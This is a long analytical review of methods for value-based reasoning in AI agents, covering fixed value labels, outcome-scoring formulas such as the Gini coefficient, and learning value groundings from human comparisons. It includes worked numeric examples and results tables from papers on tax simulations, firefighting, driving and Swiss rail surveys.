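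In *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values*, Morgan and Wyner defend a broader family of methods, which they call top-down, on similar grounds. In top-down methods, designers represent the desired behaviour formally, whereas in bottom-up methods a system learns it from data. Morgan and Wyner argue that top-down methods are well defined, which makes decisions easier to trace and explain. They add that these methods may reason more reliably than large language models, which they say handle irrelevant information poorly and make errors that prompting could not yet correct.

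The comparison with language models can go out of date with every new release. The argument from traceability should last longer, because even a very accurate model doesn't by itself give critics a list of labels to examine in advance. Designers could also ask a model to fill in the table and then review its work, which would combine the model's accuracy with a list that critics can examine.

Morgan and Wyner reviewed 57 papers on value-based reasoning, selected from three databases and two workshops. Most of the papers represent values explicitly. Morgan and Wyner list 36 that represent values as states or objects and 12 that use functions, with a little overlap, but only 4 that leave values implicit in a system's behaviour. This is partly because they searched for papers on value-based reasoning and argumentation, and so would have missed much of the work on learning from data.

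One of the implicit systems allocates school places and is meant to improve educational equality. Its rules refer to facts such as a pupil's grades or disability, but equality does not appear in the program. A parent could trace a decision to a rule, but would have to ask the designers how the rule was meant to promote equality. A table of labels makes that link explicit.

Morgan and Wyner found complexity more often than any other limitation. A system that compares many possible changes of state under many values may be too slow for real-time use. Looking up a label is fast, so a fixed table mostly avoids this problem for the agent, but the designers have to fill in the table. With 50 actions, ten yes-or-no conditions that might matter and Schwartz's nineteen values, a complete table has 50 × 1,024 × 19 cells, or 972,800. Nobody will fill that in by hand, so designers will leave out the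 conditions they think are irrelevant, and sometimes they will leave out ones that matter.

The second most common limitation was generalisability. Some systems suit only the application their designers built them for. Others are abstract enough to apply widely in theory, but researchers have not tested this, partly because they lack realistic scenarios and data. The prisoner's dilemma and the garbage game have only two and three actions respectively, so they are not much use for testing it.

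### Missing rows and disputed numbers

A change of circumstances can reverse a label. *On Conforming and Conflicting Values* (2019) models this by giving each value a number that actions can raise or lower. The same action may affect all of an agent's values in one state and few or none in another. The paper's example is someone who values both frugality and quality, which conflict in some situations and agree in others. Buying the better of two pairs of shoes promotes quality and demotes frugality if that pair costs more, but promotes both if a discount makes it the cheaper pair.

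Designers can respond by putting the condition in the row, as Serramia and colleagues do with garbage that blocks the way. This works well for prices, which everyone knows to be relevant, but it doesn't help with conditions that nobody considered. For example, what looks like garbage might be a bag that someone has put down for a moment, and carrying it to the bin would then be uncivil.

An action that the designers did not foresee has no label, so the agent needs a default. If an agent in the garbage game uses the labels directly, with the same weights of 2 and 1, kicking the garbage aside scores −1. Suppose there is no bin nearby, but the agent can throw the garbage over a wall into someone's garden. If unlisted actions count as neutral, the throw scores 0 and the agent prefers it to kicking. Forbidding unlisted actions would prevent the throw, but it would also prevent the agent from walking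 round the garbage, which is unlisted too.

A table also depends on its author's judgement, even when the author gives reasons. Serramia and colleagues explain that cleaning up all garbage in sight deserves more extreme ratings than cleaning up only what is in the way. For timeliness, they use −1 and 1 instead of −0.5 and 0.5. Ratings of −0.6 and 0.6 would fit that explanation equally well, but the obligation to clean up everything would then score 0.4 and be chosen. Their explanation determines only the order of the labels, and the choice of norm also depends on the distances between them.

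They also show how a policymaker could take labels from survey data. Using the 2017 European Values Study, they consider whether three countries should permit adoption by homosexual couples and divorce when it is justified. The two values are religion and permissiveness. The weight of religion is the share of respondents who call religion important in their lives, and the weight of permissiveness is the share who do not. The labels for adoption come from the answers that each of these groups gave when asked whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples:

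| Country | Weight: religion | Weight: permissiveness | Adoption's label: religion | Adoption's label: permissiveness | Score for permitting adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Albania | 0.72 | 0.28 | −0.64 | −0.58 | −0.62 |
| Czech Republic | 0.22 | 0.78 | −0.09 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

The method recommends permitting both adoption and divorce in Sweden and the Czech Republic and prohibiting both in Albania. In Sweden and Albania, the weights don't affect the recommendation because both labels have the same sign. A designer who filled in one table for all three countries would therefore have decided the matter for Sweden and Albania, no matter how each country weighed its values.

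Serramia and colleagues attribute the differences to how societies interpret the values. That is hard to accept for Albania, where letting homosexual couples adopt supposedly demotes permissiveness. The figure of −0.58 more plausibly reflects what non-religious Albanians think of such adoptions. The researchers assumed that people who do not find religion important represent permissiveness, so their own judgement still shaped the labels. They offer the case only as an illustration, but it shows one advantage of the approach, which is that readers can find the doubtful assumption and reject it.

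### Limiting where the system operates

Designers who cannot foresee every situation can still restrict a system to the situations they have considered. Car makers already do this for safety by giving a self-driving car an operational design domain, the set of conditions, such as road types and times of day, in which it counts as safe to operate. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to values. Its value-aligned operational design domains specify which goals a vehicle may trade off by itself, the conditions for entering and staying in the domain, and when the vehicle must hand the decision to someone else.

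In their example, a vehicle on a highway may choose among reducing emissions, saving travel time and helping traffic flow smoothly. None of these goals ranks above the others at the start. The vehicle may enter the domain only if it does not plan to leave the highway within 60 seconds. While it is there, traffic must be normal, its destination must stay the same and it must have no plan to exit within 30 seconds. The driver has agreed to a trip up to 20% longer. If the vehicle is 85% confident that the trip will exceed that limit, it asks her what to do. If it is 70% confident that it must leave the highway within 30 seconds, it hands over control.

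In *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles*, Rakow (2025) aims to anticipate value-sensitive behaviour during design instead of solving moral dilemmas after deployment. A fixed table of labels would fit this purpose. The labels would only need to be right for a highway in normal traffic, and another authority would decide everywhere else. This answers the objections well if the machine has a narrow job, such as a warehouse robot that moves shelves at night and rarely meets a situation outside its domain.

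Leaving unfamiliar situations to a human has greater drawbacks for a car on public roads. The system stops deciding by itself where people most need to know which values are at stake, and the driver must be ready to take over at short notice. Rakow and colleagues plan for a driver who isn't ready. The vehicle estimates the last moment at which her decision could still help and prepares a fallback manoeuvre in case she doesn't decide in time.

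The limits of a domain also protect people only from changes that the designers thought to mention. Rakow and colleagues discuss cyclists who feel intimidated when a vehicle passes them legally but too closely. Developers may learn only from complaints that splashing water or noise contributes to the problem, and they may not find the cause if the vehicle recorded only distance and speed. A table that labelled overtaking as neutral for cyclists' comfort would have been wrong even on an ordinary road in normal traffic.

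To find such problems early, they recommend that developers start from cautious assumptions about what people value, simulate encounters that could create conflicts, and discuss the results with the people affected. The developers then revise their assumptions and repeat the process, and they continue to collect complaints after deployment. This would make a table less dependent on one author's judgement, but the labels would change from version to version.

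Even inside the highway domain, the vehicle needs more than fixed labels, because it has to predict the results of its actions while it drives. How much time it saves by overtaking a particular truck, and how much fuel it uses, depend on the truck's speed, the gradient and the traffic ahead. The rule for consulting the driver also depends on a forecast of the travel time.

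## The case for computing labels from outcomes

A label that designers write in advance for overtaking a truck can't depend on how fast the truck turns out to be going. Designers can avoid this problem by instead writing a formula that scores any state of the world for one value. Before acting, the agent predicts the state that each action would lead to and scores it. The action's label for that value is this score minus the score of the present state or another baseline.

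### One formula, opposite labels

Equality of wealth is a convenient value to start with because economists already have a formula for inequality, the Gini coefficient. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person in a large group has everything. It equals the sum of the gaps in wealth between each pair of people, divided by the product of the average wealth and the square of the number of people.

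Suppose one of four people gives one unit to each of the other three:

| Holdings before | Holdings after | Gini before | Gini after | Label for equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 and 10 | 3, 3, 3 and 7 | 0.375 | 0.1875 | Promotes |
| 4, 4, 4 and 4 | 5, 5, 5 and 1 | 0 | 0.1875 | Demotes |

In the first row, the giver starts 8 units ahead of each of the others, who all have the same amount. The gaps add up to 24, and dividing by 4 × 16 gives a coefficient of 0.375. The gift halves the gaps, which halves the coefficient. In the second row, everyone starts with the same amount, and the gift creates gaps by making the giver poorer than the others.

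A fixed table with one row for this gift would be wrong in one of the two cases, but the formula covers every distribution.

De la Cruz and colleagues criticise static schemes for failing when the context changes, but "static" could describe either the rule or the labels. Here the designers wrote the rule beforehand and it never changes, but the labels vary with the situation. The objection therefore applies more to fixed labels than to fixed formulas. A formula can still become unsuitable, for example if the agent moves to a setting where equality means equal treatment and has little to do with wealth.

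### The average over possible paths

Researchers often use functions that state how far a norm promotes a value, but according to Serramia and colleagues they usually neglect to formalise them. One exception is the model that Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, built on the assumption that a value's worth lies in the outcomes of the actions aligned with it. They define how well a norm n aligns with a value v, from the point of view of a person or program α, as follows:

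Algn = Σₚ Σ_d Prf(pI[d], pF[d]) / Σₚ length(p)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| S, A, T | The states of the world, the actions, and the transitions between states |
| Prf(s, s′) | How much α prefers state s′ to state s with respect to v, from −1 to 1 |
| p | A path, meaning a series of transitions in which each one starts where the last one ended |
| pI[d], pF[d] | The states before and after step d of the path |
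| length(p) | The number of steps in the path |
| Σₚ, Σ_d | Sums over all paths that are possible once norm n applies, and over all steps of each path |

Prf labels each step with a number that is positive if the step promotes the value and negative if it demotes it. Algn is the average of these labels over all steps in all paths, so longer paths count for more. For example, if one path has a single step labelled −0.6 and another has three steps labelled +0.2, Algn is 0, whereas averaging each path first and then averaging the two results would give −0.2.

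There are usually too many paths to list, so Sierra and colleagues draw a random sample of paths of equal length. They use the sample to rate norms, but an agent could presumably rate an action the same way by sampling paths that begin with it.

Sierra and colleagues also treat all transitions as equally likely, which they admit is unrealistic. This assumption can reverse a label. In the wetland example, doing nothing leaves 400 birds. Releasing the stored water has a 90% chance of leaving 700 and a 10% chance of breaking the dam and leaving none, so the expected number of survivors is 630. If both outcomes were treated as equally likely, the expected number would be 350, and the release would appear to harm nature. Sierra and colleagues say that anyone who knows the probabilities can weight the paths by them.

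They test the definition on a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 6 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 9 and the other player nothing. They compare no tax, a flat tax of one third, and an incremental tax that takes nothing from a gain of 3, takes 3 from a gain of 6 and takes 5 from a gain of 9. Their first formula for equality measures inequality as the gap between the players' total holdings divided by the larger holding. The label is the inequality before the step minus the inequality after it. Suppose the players start with nothing, both cooperate in the first round, and only one defects in the second:

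| Tax | Holdings after round one | Holdings after round two | Equality label for round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 and 6 | 6 and 15 | −0.60 |
| Flat | 4 and 4 | 4 and 10 | −0.60 |
| Incremental | 3 and 3 | 3 and 7 | −0.57 |

The flat tax shrinks both players' holdings by the same factor, so it doesn't improve equality by this measure. In simulations of 20,000 ten-round games, whenever one player always made the same move and the other chose at random, the incremental tax ranked first and the other two options tied. All three tied when both players chose at random.

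This formula makes most of the averaging unnecessary. Each step's label is the difference between two scores, so when we add up the labels along a path, all the scores cancel except the first and last. For paths of the same length from the same starting point, we could rank the norms by scoring only the final states.

### A simulated tax society

Montes and Sierra (2021), in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, score only the final states. They start with the values and search for the norms that serve them best. Their simulated society has 200 agents with random wealth between 0 and 100, divided by wealth into five groups of equal size. At each step, the agents pay tax at a rate that depends on their group. Ten agents always try to evade the tax, and those who are caught owe it plus a fine. The money collected grows by 5% and goes back to the agents, with a set share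 for each group. A tax code consists of twelve numbers: five tax rates, five shares, the probability of catching an evader and the size of the fine.

The equality score is 1 minus twice the Gini coefficient. Fairness here means that evaders end up poor, and its score is twice the proportion of evaders in the poorest group, minus 1. For each code, Montes and Sierra average the scores over 500 runs of ten steps. They search with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines high-scoring codes to produce new ones. It found these two:

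| Tax code | Tax rates, from poorest to richest group | Equality score | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for equality | 20%, 29%, 26%, 35%, 27% | 0.95 | −0.28 |
| Best for fairness | 1%, 30%, 37%, 72%, 66% | 0.60 | 0.93 |

They conclude that pursuing equality is detrimental to fairness, while pursuing fairness is reasonably compatible with equality. The first claim depends on the baseline. At the start, the evaders are spread evenly over the groups, so about a fifth of them are in the poorest group and the fairness score is about −0.6. Under the equality code, 36% of them are in the poorest group and the score is −0.28, so the code promotes fairness by about 0.32 compared with the starting state. The score is negative only because the formula gives zero when half of the evaders are in the poorest group.

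In *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, Montes and Sierra (2022) define relative alignment as one code's score minus another's. They describe a baseline code with no taxes, fines or detection, which leaves everyone's wealth unchanged. They then divide the improvement over this baseline among the individual norms by averaging the difference each norm makes when it is added to the possible combinations of the others. For equality, the tax rates contribute 0.50, the chance of being caught 0.08, the redistribution 0.03 and the fine 0.01. Collecting the taxes therefore matters much more for equality than how the money is handed back.

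They contrast this with the approach of Serramia and colleagues, which takes a norm's support for a value as an input, with no further justification. In the tax society, that support depends on what happens when the norm is in force. *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (2023) applies the idea to toy tax scenarios with two and five values, where the agents differ in what they value and the search has to account for several values at once.

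### Values tied to properties that a program can check

In a tax system, equality might mean an even spread of wealth, but in a household it might mean an even split of the chores. *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d’Inverno, 2024) proposes keeping such meanings together in a value taxonomy, a network that runs from general concepts to specific ones. Some nodes are only labels, such as "fairness" and, below it, "reciprocity". The others are properties that a program can check in a given state, and these can appear only at the bottom. Each node can have an importance, and a parent's importance is an average of its children's.

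Their example is uHelp, an app through which people find help with everyday tasks. For a community of single mothers, fairness at first meant balanced give and take, because they wanted to keep out members who asked for help and never offered any. A community supporting older people rejected this, since the older people usually only ask. For them, fairness meant dividing the work evenly among the volunteers. The single mothers then adopted that idea as well, alongside their own. Osman and d’Inverno give the properties these illustrative weights:

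| Property | Importance for single mothers | Importance for the group supporting older people |
|---|---|---|
| Members' requests are in proportion to their offers of help | 0.8 | 0 |
| Members' requests are in proportion to how often they are chosen to help | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks are spread evenly among volunteers | 0.7 | 0.9 |

They score a community's behaviour by multiplying the degree to which it satisfies each property by that property's importance, then averaging the results. In one of their calculations, two properties have importances of 1 and 0.5 and are satisfied to degrees of 0.5 and 0.9, so the score is (0.5 + 0.45)/2, or 0.475.

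The same action can get opposite labels in the two communities. Suppose the app starts rewarding members who offer help. Offers increase, and satisfaction of the first property rises by 0.2. But a few members take most of the tasks, and satisfaction of the third property falls by 0.1. For the single mothers, the gain of 0.8 × 0.2 outweighs the loss of 0.7 × 0.1, so the reward promotes fairness. For the group supporting older people, only the loss counts, so the reward demotes fairness.

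Osman and d'Inverno also allow properties of an action itself, such as whether it is permitted. A designer could use such a property to represent an objection to lying even when the lie turns out well.

### The need to predict outcomes

An agent can compute a label in advance only if it can predict what its action will lead to. Montes and Sierra can do this because they wrote the rules of their society, in which evaders always evade and everyone else always pays. In a real country, a tax rate of 72% would tempt some honest people to start evading or to earn less, and the scores would change. Their method allows for agents who make decisions, but someone would have to model those decisions. They also acknowledge that the search can require too much computation for complex models.

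One response is to choose an environment that is easier to model. In *Four Settings and a Proposal*, Noriega and Plaza concentrate on online systems in which every action passes through the system's interface, such as a platform that matches riders with drivers. They assume that a limited set of observable variables describes the state, and that these variables change only when an action takes effect or the system recognises an outside event. This makes the present state much easier to measure, but it doesn't determine the next state, because the participants still make their own decisions and the system has no access to how they make them.

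Noriega and Plaza's *On Autonomy, Governance, and Values* recommends simulating the people affected by a policy and repeating the simulation under different assumptions. In its example of urban water use, a city could test whether subsidies for water-saving devices still reduce consumption if households respond differently than expected. This method is less useful for a vehicle that has seconds to decide than for a city that has months.

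Fixed labels depend on predictions, as computed labels do. A designer who gives kicking garbage aside a −1 for civility has predicted that the garbage might spill or block someone's path, and has built that prediction into the number. A formula that computes the label from the predicted outcome keeps the prediction separate from the judgement about what matters. After acting, the agent can compare the state it predicted with the state it observes, and improve its predictive model without changing the formula.

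### Formulas that measure something else

An agent with perfect predictions could still get the labels wrong if its formula captures only a proxy, something that usually but not always accompanies the value. Montes and Sierra call their own formulas proxies. Their fairness score, for example, depends only on how many evaders are in the poorest group. In a sample run under the equality code, most of the evaders became the richest members of society, which the researchers say clearly offends our sense of what a fair tax code should produce.

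The code with the best fairness score has a different fault. It takes 72% and 66% from the two richest groups at every step, largely because undetected evaders end up there. Most law-abiding agents finish in the lower half of the original range of wealth. This doesn't reduce the fairness score, and it helps the equality score, because a society where nearly everyone has become poorer can have a low Gini coefficient.

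Searching for the best score makes the problem worse, because some of the thousands of possible codes will score well for reasons the designers never intended, and a search that uses only the score will keep them. A wrong formula can distort the agent's labels for all actions, while a wrong label in a table misleads it about only one.

Even experts write formulas that don't match their descriptions. Sierra and colleagues say one of their equality formulas favours personal gain only if equality does not fall. But if two players hold 6 each and the first gains 9 while the second gains nothing, equality falls and the formula still gives the first player's preference as +0.3. Osman and d'Inverno describe fairness among the single mothers as not asking for more help than one volunteers. But their printed property requires a ratio of requests to offers above 1, so a member who asks ten times and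 offers twice satisfies it.

Defenders of the method can point out that one worked case is enough to expose either mistake, because anyone can read the formulas. A community or designer can also revise a formula that gives bad results. Osman and d'Inverno imagine a version of uHelp that compares how often members ask for help with how often they have been chosen to give it. Some members volunteer but are never chosen, so the app stops them from asking for anything. The community then adds the property that counts offers. In the tax society, a designer who noticed the rich evaders could score the evaders' average rank in wealth instead of counting only those at the bottom.

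These replies are convincing as long as someone inspects the results before they affect anyone, as designers can with a simulated tax code. They are weaker for an agent that computes labels while it runs and acts on them immediately. Adding formulas for other values would catch some of the harm, but only harm to those values.

### Values without an agreed measure

Equality is one of the easier values to measure, but people still disagree about how. If four people's holdings of 2, 2, 2 and 10 all double, the Gini coefficient stays at 0.375, but the gap between the richest person and the others grows from 8 to 16. The doubling is therefore neutral for equality if we measure it by the Gini coefficient, but demotes it if we measure it by the gap.

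Such disagreements don't always affect the decision. Sierra and colleagues compared four formulas for equality in the prisoner's dilemma, including one that rewards only the player's own gain and so hardly measures equality. When the player whose preferences they measured moved at random and the opponent always defected, the other three formulas ranked the incremental tax highest. When that player always cooperated and the opponent moved at random, only the first formula did. The second and third ranked all three options equally, and the own-gain formula ranked having no tax highest. Designers can at least run several formulas side by side to find out when they need to settle the disagreement.

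There is no established index for tradition or self-direction. Noriega and Plaza propose that the people involved agree on observable features of the particular system, and then on scoring functions and targets for those features. In a city's traffic system, for example, they could measure safety by the number and severity of accidents. If people cannot agree on how to score degrees of a value, they may still agree on critical states that the system must reach or avoid, which requires only a yes-or-no judgment.

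Osman and d'Inverno accept that some concepts may remain abstract for a while. In their taxonomy for uHelp, "fair reward" comes under fairness but has no property attached to it. Omitting the property is more honest than inventing a number, but the app then cannot label any action as promoting or demoting fair reward. People can often say which of two outcomes better respects a tradition even if they can't define what they are measuring, and a system could learn a scoring function from such comparisons.

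## The case for learning labels from people

A firefighter who can't write a formula for professional conduct can often say which of two ways of tackling a fire was more professional. If people make enough of these judgements, a program can learn a scoring function from them. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learn one function per value in this way. Designers still name the values, but people's answers determine what each name means in the domain, which is called its grounding.

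One test case is a simulated fire in a high-rise building, with two values. Proximity means saving as many lives as possible, and professionalism means following good firefighting practice. Evacuating the occupants promotes proximity, but it may demote professionalism if the fire is intense and the crew knows little about the building, because the firefighters then risk their own lives. Each value's function therefore takes the state and the action as inputs and returns a number. The numbers for all the values form a reward vector. To score a sequence of actions for a value, the program adds up that value's numbers over all the steps.

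### From comparisons to scores

To learn from comparisons, a program needs a formula that connects them to scores. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the scores of two courses of action, τ and τ′, into a number between 0 and 1:

p = exp A(τ) / (exp A(τ) + exp A(τ′))

Here A is the score for one value. If the scores are equal, p is 0.5, and it approaches 1 as τ pulls ahead. People's answers use the same scale: y is close to 1 if τ serves the value much better and close to 0 if τ′ does. The program adjusts its scoring function to minimise this loss over N comparisons:

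L = −(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The loss is lowest when p equals y in every comparison.

Their running example has two routes to the same destination, one through the city centre and one on the highway, and two values, efficiency and sustainability. To show a complete fit, we can add a country road and some invented travel times and fuel use:

| Route | Minutes | Litres of fuel |
|---|---|---|
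| City centre | 18 | 2.0 |
| Highway | 21 | 1.2 |
| Country road | 27 | 1.6 |

Suppose people make two comparisons for each value. The difference in scores that makes p equal to y is log(y/(1 − y)):

| Comparison | y for efficiency | Difference in score | y for sustainability | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City centre over highway | 0.574 | +0.3 | 0.310 | −0.8 |
| Highway over country road | 0.646 | +0.6 | 0.599 | +0.4 |

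Suppose also that each score has the form a × minutes + b × litres. The city route takes 3 minutes less than the highway and 0.8 litres more. The highway takes 6 minutes and 0.4 litres less than the country road. For efficiency, this gives two equations:

−3a + 0.8b = 0.3

−6a − 0.4b = 0.6

The solution is a = −0.1 and b = 0, so efficiency falls by 0.1 with every minute and doesn't depend on fuel. With −0.8 and 0.4 on the right-hand side, the same equations give a = 0 and b = −1 for sustainability, so it falls by 1 with every litre and doesn't depend on time. The program has learned both relationships from four answers.

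The system can now score a route that nobody has compared. A route that takes 24 minutes and 0.9 litres scores −2.4 for efficiency and −0.9 for sustainability, while the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. Taking the new route instead of the highway therefore demotes efficiency by 0.3 and promotes sustainability by 0.3.

Real answers are less consistent, and the relation between features and values is often nonlinear. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore train neural networks by changing their parameters in small steps that reduce the loss.

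A score by itself doesn't show whether an action promotes or demotes a value. For example, adding 5 to every route's efficiency score wouldn't change how the routes compare. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, the learned score of each compared course of action equals its true score plus the same unknown constant. To tell whether an action promotes or demotes the value, a designer has to subtract the score of a baseline, such as doing nothing, which cancels the constant.

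### The need for degrees

It would be easier to ask people only which option is better, but the order of the options under each value is not always enough. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* shows this with three options. For the first value, option 1 is best and option 2 worst. For the second value, it is the other way round. Option 3 is in between for both. Someone prefers option 1 overall, then option 2, then option 3. Two groundings fit the order under each value:

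| Option | First grounding | Second grounding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| 2 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| 3 | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.3 and 0.7 |

With the first grounding, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give total scores of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, which match the person's preferences. With the second, option 3's total is 0.3 times option 1's plus 0.7 times option 2's, so it always lies between them and no weights can put option 3 last.

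That is why the 2026 journal article uses degrees. Few people could say that one route is better to a degree of 0.574, so Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest asking people to rate each route, for example from 1 to 5, and using the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the ratings into a degree, y. Ratings of 4 and 3 give a y of 0.73, and ratings of 5 and 3 give 0.88. This works only if people use the scale in the same way for every value. If they spread their ratings more widely for sustainability than for efficiency, differences in sustainability will look larger than they are.

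### What a value means and how much a person cares about it

Once the program has a grounding, it can learn each person's weights from her choices. Suppose a driver's weights for efficiency and sustainability add up to 1, and she takes the highway instead of the city route. She gives up 0.3 of efficiency for 0.8 of sustainability, so her sustainability weight is at least 0.3/1.1, or about 0.27. If she also prefers the highway to the new route, she refuses to give up 0.3 of efficiency for 0.3 of sustainability, so the weight is at most 0.5.

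Keeping these steps separate allows one set of labels to be used for many people, but a mistake in the labels will also distort the weights. If the program had learned that the highway was only 0.1 better than the city route for sustainability, the driver's first choice would imply a weight of at least 0.75 on sustainability. The program would overestimate how much she cares about sustainability because it had underestimated how much fuel the highway saves.

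### Why behaviour is weaker evidence

Observing what people do is usually easier than asking them to compare alternatives. Inverse reinforcement learning uses observed behaviour to find a reward function under which that behaviour would be optimal, but many reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues illustrate this with one state and three actions, a, b and c. If someone who cares only about one value always chooses a, then a must serve that value best. But scores of 1, 0.5 and −1 for a, b and c fit this choice as well as scores of 1, −1 and 0.5. An agent that can't do a needs to know whether b or c is better, and the person's choices don't show this. A single comparison between b and c would show which is better.

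People also rarely act on only one value. A fire crew that contains a fire instead of entering the building may be trying to act professionally, save the people next door or obey orders. When people are instead asked which of two actions is more professional, they know which value to consider.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore learn the grounding from comparisons and use behaviour only for the weights. They expect behavioural data to be relatively easy to collect in the real world. With the grounding fixed, their test cases have only two or three weights left to estimate, but even these can be ambiguous. One of their simulated drivers, on a road network based on Shanghai's, had weights of 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency. The program estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Roads that save time in this network also tend to save fuel, so both sets of weights lead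 to nearly the same routes. The estimated weights still ranked 95% of random pairs of routes as the driver would. The error would matter more if the driver switched to a car that used much more fuel at high speed.

### Coherence and representativeness

Two measures show how well a learned model fits a group of people. Coherence measures how well the grounding fits their judgements about single values. For each person, we calculate the share of comparisons on which the grounding agrees with her about which option serves the value better, or agrees that both serve it equally. We then average these shares. Representativeness does the same for people's overall preferences, using the weights the model assigns to each person.

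Suppose the grounding agrees with Ann on 9 of her 10 comparisons and with Ben on 2 of his 4. The coherence is (0.9 + 0.5)/2, or 0.7. If we pooled the comparisons, the result would be higher, at 11/14 or 0.79, because Ann answered more of them.

For whole societies, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues sort people into groups whose members share the same weights, rather than giving each person their own. Adding groups usually improves representativeness, so they use a third measure, conciseness, to favor models whose groups are distinct. Conciseness is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar groups disagree.

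Coherence is an average, so it can hide disagreement with a minority. Among ten people, a coherence of 0.9 could mean that the grounding disagrees with each person on 10% of their comparisons, or that it agrees with nine of them on every comparison and with the other on none.

### Tests with simulated people

In the journal article, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues test the method on simulated people whose values they set themselves, so they can compare the learned grounding with the true one. They used 10,000 comparisons for the fire and 7,000 for the road network, and repeated each experiment ten times. They then checked how often the two groundings ranked 1,000 random pairs the same way under several sets of weights. The groundings agreed on about 99% of pairs for the fire and 100% for the roads.

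The road network was an easy test because the program received as inputs the same three quantities that defined the values: fuel use, travel time and a penalty for discomfort. The fire was harder because the labels followed rules that depended on the situation. In both tests, the simulated people reported without error the exact degree to which each action promoted or demoted a value. To estimate the weights, the researchers also gave the program each person's complete decision rule instead of a sample of choices. An observer of real people would have less information.

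A later conference paper by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues drops the exact degrees and asks only which option is better or whether they are equal. Its program starts with a fixed set of comparisons. While it learns how to act, it keeps asking people about the behaviour it is currently trying out. The researchers compared it with a version that uses only the fixed set, and with PbMORL, an existing method that also asks questions as it learns. They simulated 15 firefighters and 28 drivers, and tested the results on comparisons that they had held back:

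| Test case | Method | Representativeness | Coherence for each value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | Fixed set only | 0.915 | Professionalism 0.860, proximity 0.858 |
| Fire | PbMORL | 0.922 | Professionalism 0.863, proximity 0.920 |
| Fire | New method | 0.968 | Professionalism 0.967, proximity 0.951 |
| Driving | Fixed set only | 0.771 | Achievement 0.775, safety 0.682, comfort 0.628 |
| Driving | PbMORL | 0.890 | Achievement 0.884, safety 0.750, comfort 0.649 |
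| Driving | New method | 0.908 | Achievement 0.886, safety 0.883, comfort 0.748 |

The new method had the highest average in every column, though its lead over PbMORL for achievement was negligible. The extra questions matter because an agent maximising a learned score will find courses of action unlike those people compared at the start. With only the fixed set, the grounding for the fire matched about 86% of the test comparisons, but agents trained on it performed very badly.

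Even the new method got about a quarter of the comparisons for comfort wrong. Disagreement among the simulated drivers can't explain this, because the researchers gave them all the same grounding. With real drivers, a coherence of 0.75 could come from poor learning, different ideas of comfort, or both, and we couldn't tell which from the number alone.

### Choices by Swiss rail travellers

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* uses data from a Swiss survey in which 388 rail travellers each made nine choices between two routes, giving 3,492 choices in all. The routes differed in travel time, price, number of changes and headway (the interval between trains). The researchers assumed that three values guided the choices: time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort.

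The researchers counted one route as more comfortable than another if it had both fewer changes and a shorter headway, and they defined time and cost efficiency by travel time and price. The survey did not ask the travellers which route was more comfortable. The learned grounding reached a coherence of 1.0 for all three values, which shows that the networks could reproduce the researchers' definitions, but not that the travellers agreed with them.

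The travellers' choices do test the weights. These are the results for the method and two alternatives:

| Model | Representativeness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| One set of weights for everyone | 0.807 | 1.0 |
| Three groups with their own weights | 0.845 | 1.0 |
| Grounding first, then one set of weights | 0.750 | 1.0 |
| One scoring function without separate values | 0.964 | About 0.5 or lower |

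The three groups look plausible. About 262 travellers gave most weight to comfort, 88 to time and 38 to cost. The program did not use trip purpose to form the groups, but business travellers made up 23% of the group that cared most about time, compared with 9% of the whole sample. People on shopping trips made up 16% of the group that cared most about cost, compared with 8% overall.

But the comfort label may reflect more than comfort. In 28% of cases, one route had fewer changes and the other a shorter headway, and the researchers left the program to learn which was more comfortable. With one set of weights for everyone, the program put 99% of the weight on comfort and almost none on time or cost. The researchers suggest that the 28% of cases they left open may have made this possible. Since the comfort network also received the price and travel time, it could have labelled a route comfortable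 because travellers chose it for being cheap or fast.

This is a risk of learning the grounding and the weights together, as this paper does. The joint method prioritizes coherence, but where the comparisons don't settle what a value means, it can adopt whichever meaning best predicts people's choices. This freedom helps explain why it scored 0.807, while learning the grounding first scored 0.750, but it also makes it harder to separate what comfort means from how much people care about it.

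The scoring function without separate values fitted the choices much better than any other model. The researchers conclude that a weighted sum of simple values can't fully explain what the travellers wanted. An agent that used the better-fitting function might choose better trains for the average traveller, but it would have no separate labels for cost and comfort.

### The assumption of a shared meaning

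All of these methods look for one grounding for the whole society. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that people nearly agree on what the values mean but may weigh them very differently. They give medicine as an example of a field with such a near-consensus. They argue that without a shared grounding, we would have no basis for comparing people's weights.

The assumption fails in the uHelp communities, where Osman and d'Inverno found two ideas of fairness. Suppose 100 people compare policies A and B. Seventy think of fairness as balanced give and take and consider A fairer, while 30 think of it as an even spread of the work and consider B fairer. The fit will set p to 0.7, so A's fairness score will be about 0.85 higher than B's, and the label will have the wrong sign for the 30 people who consider B fairer. The coherence on this pair is 0.7.

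The program then has to explain why those 30 people keep choosing policy B. If B is also cheaper, the program may infer that they care less about fairness than about money, although they chose B because they thought it fairer. The program would then wrongly treat a disagreement about what fairness means as a difference in priorities.

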